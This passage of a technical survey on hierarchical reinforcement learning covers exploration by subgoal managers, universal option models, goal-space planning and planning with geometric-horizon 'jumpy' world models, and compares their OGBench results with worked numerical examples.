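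To test that, they built two agents without a manager. One switched at intervals between a policy that pursued the task and a policy that pursued random goals. The other switched at random among five policies that all pursued the task. Each agent matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, and at least one of them matched it on every task. Switching every few steps usually worked much better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration that stays on one course for a while, and that an agent can explore this way without a hierarchy. They noted that, in 2008, Jong and colleagues had also identified exploration as a key benefit of options.

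This is strong evidence about HIRO on those tasks, where the goals were simply positions. Director's results are consistent with it. In the mazes, an exploration bonus for single actions was not enough, but a manager that kept to one unfamiliar goal for eight steps succeeded. Hafner and colleagues did not establish which parts of Director were responsible for this success, so their results cannot show that a hierarchy was necessary.

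The offline results are harder to explain by exploration, because every method learns from the same recordings. In the giant maze with the four-legged robot, both flat methods in the table scored zero, while the hierarchical ones scored between 54% and 72%. Longer jumps cannot fully explain this gap either, since the action-sequence method also decides several steps at a time. Two plausible explanations are that nearby subgoals give a clearer signal and that the hierarchical methods generalise better when each level can ignore different details.

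Flat methods match or beat the hierarchies on other tasks. Implicit Q-learning solved the 3 × 3 puzzle every time, and the action-sequence method did about as well as QSO with two and three cubes. In Hyeon and colleagues' tests, implicit Q-learning scored 69% with two cubes, compared with 43% for the best hierarchy. With four cubes, implicit Q-learning fell to 1%, while the hierarchy scored 28%. HIQL's average in the table is below that of both flat methods, so adding a manager can also lower performance. Long mazes do not always require a manager, since DCRL did well in the giant humanoid maze without one, although it used far more data.

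A different reply is that hierarchies should be tested on many tasks rather than one. Klissarov and colleagues compare a hierarchy to a software library, which takes effort to write but saves effort when it is reused. Slightly worse final behaviour on each task may be acceptable if the agent can learn many tasks from less data. Nachum and colleagues named transfer as a possible benefit but did not test it.

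FuN offers some early evidence for it. Game-playing agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames. Vezhnevets and colleagues took a FuN agent trained that way, made the manager's time scale four times longer, and continued training with the agent choosing a new action at every frame. It learned better than agents trained from scratch on every game they tried, while a flat agent benefited from the same kind of transfer only on *Ms. Pacman*. The manager had learned which changes in the game were worth pursuing, and much of that still applied when the worker had to produce them with different actions.

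## Planning over goal-conditioned policies with multi-step models

A manager such as FuN's learns which subgoals lead to high return under one reward function, and must relearn this if the rewards change. A planner could compute new subgoals without further experience if it could predict where the worker will end up and how much reward the worker will collect on the way. Unlike a goal-conditioned value function, an option model contains both predictions.

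### Separating the route from the reward

The reward half of an option model becomes wrong as soon as the rewards change, even if the option still visits the same states. Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues (2014), in *Universal Option Models*, replaced it with a prediction of those visits. For an option $o$ that starts in $s$ and stops after $T$ steps, the discounted number of visits to state $x$ is

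$$u(x \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+k} = x]\Big]$$

The other half of the model, the discounted distribution over end states $p_\gamma$, stays as it was. Let $r_\pi(x)$ be the expected reward for one step of the option's policy from $x$. The missing reward half is then

$$r(s,o) = \sum_x u(x \mid s,o)\, r_\pi(x)$$

Suppose an option walks from cell 40 of the corridor to cell 43 and stops there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits to cells 40, 41 and 42 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If every step has a reward of $-1$, the reward half of the option's model is $-2.71$. If the reward for the step out of cell 41 changes to $-5$, the reward half becomes $-1 - 4.5 - 0.81 = -6.31$, and the agent can compute this without running the option again. The option's policy does not change, though, so it still walks through cell 41.

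Yao and colleagues extended the method to large problems by predicting visits to features instead of states. They tested it on a database of about 1.5 million academic articles, in which each search query was a new reward function and an option followed references from one article to the next. Evaluating 10,000 queries took 1.21 seconds, compared with 9.65 seconds for an earlier kind of option model that had to learn the reward half for each query. The 1.21 seconds excludes the time spent learning to predict visits. In a second test, on a strategy game, that learning took 81 seconds, so the method is worthwhile only when there are many reward functions.

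Each option still needs its own model, and an agent that can pursue any state as a goal has one option for each state. It can either plan with a few of those goals or learn one model that takes the goal as an input.

### Planning among a few subgoals

*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* takes the first approach. For each state $s$ and nearby subgoal $g$, the agent learns the discounted reward on the way to $g$, $r(s,g)$, and the discounted probability of reaching it, $\Gamma(s,g)$. In an option model, $r(s,g)$ is the reward part and $\Gamma(s,g)$ is the transition part's entry for $g$. Both are value functions that take the goal as an input, so the agent can learn them with the same methods as a UVFA.

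The planner runs value iteration over the subgoals alone, then extends the result to the states around them:

$$\tilde v(g) = \max_{g'} \big[\tilde r(g,g') + \tilde\Gamma(g,g')\,\tilde v(g')\big], \qquad v(s) = \max_{g} \big[r(s,g) + \Gamma(s,g)\,\tilde v(g)\big]$$

The tildes mark averages over all the states that count as subgoal $g$. In the pinball task, a subgoal is a small area of the board at any velocity, so the average combines states in which the ball is moving in opposite directions, which is the problem of merged states again. Planning is also limited to routes that pass through subgoals.

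To keep these errors out of the final policy, the agent uses $v$ only as guidance. An ordinary learner receives the reward $r_{t+1} + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$, which gives it immediate feedback on whether a step made progress. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra terms cancel except for $-v(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same even if $v$ is wrong.

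The guidance sped up learning in the four rooms and in pinball, where learners with and without it eventually reached the same performance. But when the learner was a deep network, the extra terms were sometimes ten times larger than the environment's reward, and the network settled on a poor policy despite the guarantee about which policy is best. Limiting the size of the terms solved the problem.

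Model errors of up to 20% in some areas did little harm, but barely trained models misled the learner.

The placement of subgoals mattered more. In one test, a pool of lava appeared on the shorter of two routes to the goal. The agent stored expected visits separately from rewards, much as in a universal option model, so it only had to update its reward estimates. It switched routes fastest when a subgoal was on the longer route. But without the lava, an agent whose only nearby subgoal was on the longer route learned to take that route. The method assumes that someone has already chosen suitable subgoals.

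### Predicting the state after a random time

In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) take the second approach. They train one network to predict the results of pursuing any goal over a range of time scales. They call it a geometric horizon model because it predicts the state after a random, geometrically distributed number of steps.

The model generates samples of the state in which an agent would stop if it followed the policy $\pi_g$ for goal $g$ and had probability $1-\lambda$ of stopping after each step. The agent stops after $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps on average, or 50 for $\lambda = 0.98$. Contrastive reinforcement learning samples future states at times drawn from the same distribution, but it scores these states instead of generating them, and it takes them from recorded behaviour instead of from $\pi_g$.

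The samples also give the policy's value for any reward that depends on the state. The average reward over the samples, multiplied by $1/(1-\lambda)$, estimates the expected return with discount factor $\lambda$. We can therefore choose the reward function after training, as with a universal option model.

The network learns by bootstrapping. Write $m_\lambda(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the distribution of the stopping state after action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

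$$m_\lambda(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,p(\cdot \mid s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_\lambda(\cdot \mid s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_g$ takes in the next state $s'$. Either the clock stops the agent in $s'$, or the agent is in the same position as if it had started there. The recorded transitions can come from any behaviour, because the model asks $\pi_g$ for the next action. To turn this into a generator of states, Farebrother and colleagues use flow matching, in which the network changes random noise into a plausible state through a series of small adjustments.

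Predictions over long horizons are the hardest to learn this way. Adding a training objective that builds some long predictions from shorter ones reduced the error in the predicted distribution by up to 28% in the giant maze. It hardly changed the success of the planner, which mostly used horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where predictions trained with the simpler objective were already accurate enough.

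### Chaining policies with a constant chance of switching

A plan is a sequence of goals. After each step, the agent switches to the next goal with a fixed probability, and it keeps the last goal until the episode ends. In the options framework, each stage except the last is an option that can start anywhere, follows $\pi_g$, and has the same termination probability $\beta$ in every state. Farebrother and colleagues themselves describe their method as planning over options with a simple termination condition. (They write $\alpha$ for the switching probability and $\beta$ for the quantity that is called $\lambda$ here.)

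To continue with a goal for one more step, the agent must avoid switching, and the episode must survive the discount, which acts like a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. The two together give an effective discount of

$$\lambda = \gamma(1-\beta)$$

A constant $\beta$ makes the model simpler. A universal option model needs separate predictions for the states an option visits and the states where it stops, because an option may pass through a corridor and always stop at the door. If the option is equally likely to stop anywhere, the two distributions have the same shape. For rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in, the full option model is then

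$$r(s,o) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim m_\lambda}\big[r(x)\big], \qquad p_\gamma(x \mid s,o) = \frac{\gamma-\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,m_\lambda(x)$$

One generator of states therefore supplies both halves.

Consider a plan with two goals, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.02$. The effective discount for the first goal is $0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.9702$, so the first stage ends with probability 0.0298 at each step. Of this, 0.01 is the chance that the episode ends and 0.0198 the chance that the agent switches. The weights of the two stages are the corresponding shares:

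$$w_1 = \frac{0.01}{0.0298} \approx 0.336, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.0198}{0.0298} \approx 0.664$$

To evaluate the plan, the planner samples a state $x_1$ from the model for the first goal, with discount 0.9702. It then starts from $x_1$ and samples $x_2$ from the model for the second goal, with discount 0.99. The estimated return is

$$\frac{w_1\, r(x_1) + w_2\, r(x_2)}{1-\gamma}$$

averaged over many such pairs. Farebrother and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if the model is exact, for any number of goals and with a different switching probability at each stage. For stage $k$ of a longer plan, the weight is

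$$w_k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\lambda_k}\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\gamma-\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 at the final goal and 0 elsewhere. If the agent heads straight for the goal, 20% of its sampled states are at the goal, which gives a value of $100 \times 0.2 = 20$. If it heads for a doorway first, none of the first-stage samples are at the goal but 40% of the second-stage samples are, which gives a value of $100 \times 0.664 \times 0.4 \approx 26.6$. The planner therefore selects the route through the doorway.

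### Searching for a plan

Any state can be a subgoal, so the planner cannot compare every sequence of subgoals and instead uses the model to propose candidates. In the mazes, it samples a chain of states the agent might pass through while pursuing the final goal. In the cube tasks, it samples states that might follow under the recorded behaviour. For each chain, it also samples a first action, then estimates the return of the whole plan. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and, in the main experiments, plans again at the next step. The random switching therefore happens only in the planner's predictions, and the agent can keep the same subgoal for as long as it looks best.

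Each jump covers many steps, which limits the number of predictions in a chain, but the search is still large. For most types of policy, planning in the four-cube task used 1,024 candidates, 128 samples per candidate and five jumps per sample, or about 655,000 jumps per decision. Planning every five steps instead of every step avoided most of this computation and usually had little effect on success. However, with policies trained by contrastive learning, the success rate with four cubes fell from 39% to zero.

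### Results on OGBench

Farebrother and colleagues tested the planner on OGBench with five types of goal-conditioned policy, each pretrained on the standard recordings. Their main comparison uses a two-level policy that imitates the recordings. The upper level proposes a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and the lower level chooses the action. The table shows success rates alongside those of HIQL and SHARSA, which also choose subgoals but learn to do so during training.

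| Task | HIQL | SHARSA | Two-level imitation, no planning | Two-level imitation, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 96 | 91 | 94 | 94 |
| Same robot, large maze | 91 | 88 | 78 | 92 |
| Same robot, giant maze | 65 | 56 | 42 | 79 |
| One cube | 15 | 70 | 80 or 84 | 97 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 60 | 76 or 70 | 77 |
| Three cubes | 3 | 50 | 64 or 54 | 83 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 9 | 24 or 34 | 67 |

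The cube tasks have two scores without planning because the paper reports different numbers in two of its tables. Chance could explain the differences, since each score comes from few attempts. The gain from planning depends on which score is the baseline. With four cubes, it is either 43 or 33 points, large either way, but with two cubes it is either 1 or 7.

Planning did not help in the medium maze, where the two-level policy already succeeded 94% of the time. It helped more as tasks got longer. But on one of the five four-cube tasks, no type of policy succeeded more than 20% of the time, even with planning.

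The other types of policy show that success without planning is a poor guide to success with it:

| Policy | Medium maze, without → with planning | Giant maze | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 88 → 97 | 16 → 29 | 0 → 39 |
| Values of the recorded behaviour | 56 → 87 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 60 |
| Plain imitation | 49 → 85 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 76 |
| Q-learning with its own policy | 65 → 65 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 57 |
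| Two-level imitation | 94 → 94 | 42 → 79 | 24 → 67 |

Plain imitation never solved the four-cube tasks without planning but had the highest score with it. This is probably because moving one cube takes only a short stretch of behaviour, which the policy had learned well, and the planner supplied the order. In the giant maze, planning did not bring a similar improvement for three of the five policies.

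### How much comes from combining policies?

The same framework includes two simpler planners. If the agent switches policies after every step, a plan is a sequence of primitive actions. If it never switches after the first action, the planner only picks one policy for the rest of the episode. Averaged over the types of policy and the long tasks, the full method's success rate was 201% higher than that of action-level planning and 89% higher than that of picking a single policy. For the action-level planner, Farebrother and colleagues trained a one-step model with the same kind of network and training procedure, so the comparison is a fair test of longer predictions. However, relative gains can look large when the starting success rate is low, since a rise from 1% to 3% is a 200% gain.

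Some of the improvement comes from choosing a good first action. The planner normally compares sampled first actions along with the subgoals. When it compared only subgoals and let the policy pick the action, plain imitation's score in the large maze fell from 73% to 24%, close to the 18% it scored without planning. Contrastive learning's score with four cubes fell from 39% to zero. These policies choose actions with a lot of randomness, so filtering out bad actions helps them greatly. For the two-level policy, the change made almost no difference in the giant maze or with four cubes, which is better evidence that the sequence of subgoals is useful in itself.

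The results also depend on how the planner finds candidates. In the giant maze, the two-level policy's success rate fell from 79% to 35% when candidates came from the recorded behaviour instead of from pursuing the goal. With four cubes, the opposite change reduced the success rate from 67% to 9%. The designers chose the better source for each type of task.

### What the designers still supply

The experiments are good evidence that a planner can treat goals as options and solve simulated tasks that the underlying policies cannot solve alone. The agent gets a model for every goal from one network and needs no further training when the task changes.

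The method does not learn when its options should stop. Its designers set the switching probabilities by hand, and in the cube tasks they also lengthened the plans for each extra cube. Most policies used a two-stage plan for one cube and a five-stage plan for four. An agent facing an unfamiliar task would have to work out the number of stages itself.

A constant switching probability also does not depend on whether the agent has reached its subgoal. In most of the cube plans, the early stages had an effective horizon of 20 steps and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the switching probability was about 4% per step. The planner therefore predicts that the robot arm will switch to the next subgoal within five steps about 19% of the time, perhaps before it has picked up the cube. The planner can still choose well if early switching affects good and bad plans alike, but its estimates mix completed stages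 with interrupted ones. Farebrother and colleagues suggest state-dependent switching probabilities for future work, along with learning the policies and the model together.

They also suggest predicting compressed descriptions instead of complete states. *H-JEPA* (2026) learns such descriptions at several levels from images, so that a high-level planner can measure progress towards a location without matching the robot's exact pose.

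### Models of options that really stop

*Escaping the One-Step Trap* (Luo and Li, 2026) restores the stopping rule. Its models predict the state in which an option stops, how long it takes and how much reward it collects. They also predict whether the option stopped by itself or the episode ended, because the agent can collect more reward only in the first case.

The predicted duration and reward depend on the predicted end state, because a single average duration would discount quick arrivals too heavily. In a task with a risky shortcut, planning with predictions that ignored the end state lowered success by 29 percentage points.

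Luo and Li compared several models on four simulated tasks, using the same eight options throughout. A model that predicts a single average outcome for each option solved 54.75% of episodes with 256 predictions of the dynamics per decision. A model based on the one by Farebrother and colleagues solved 48.12% with 4,096 predictions. Predicting an average was enough because the outcomes were nearly certain. Models that generate a range of outcomes did better where outcomes branched at random or the recordings covered only short stretches.

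No model could make up for unsuitable options. With options that acted at random, every model scored zero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on a task with pads. Options that only moved in a fixed direction also scored zero on the pad task, although they lasted about 56 steps, as long as the successful ones. Replacing them with options that reached useful subgoals raised average success over the four tasks by more than 41 points.

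These options stop when they should, but a designer chose all eight of them. The comparison therefore does not test whether a model can predict a proper stopping point for a goal it has never seen. Farebrother and colleagues' model accepts any state as a goal but relies on random stopping.
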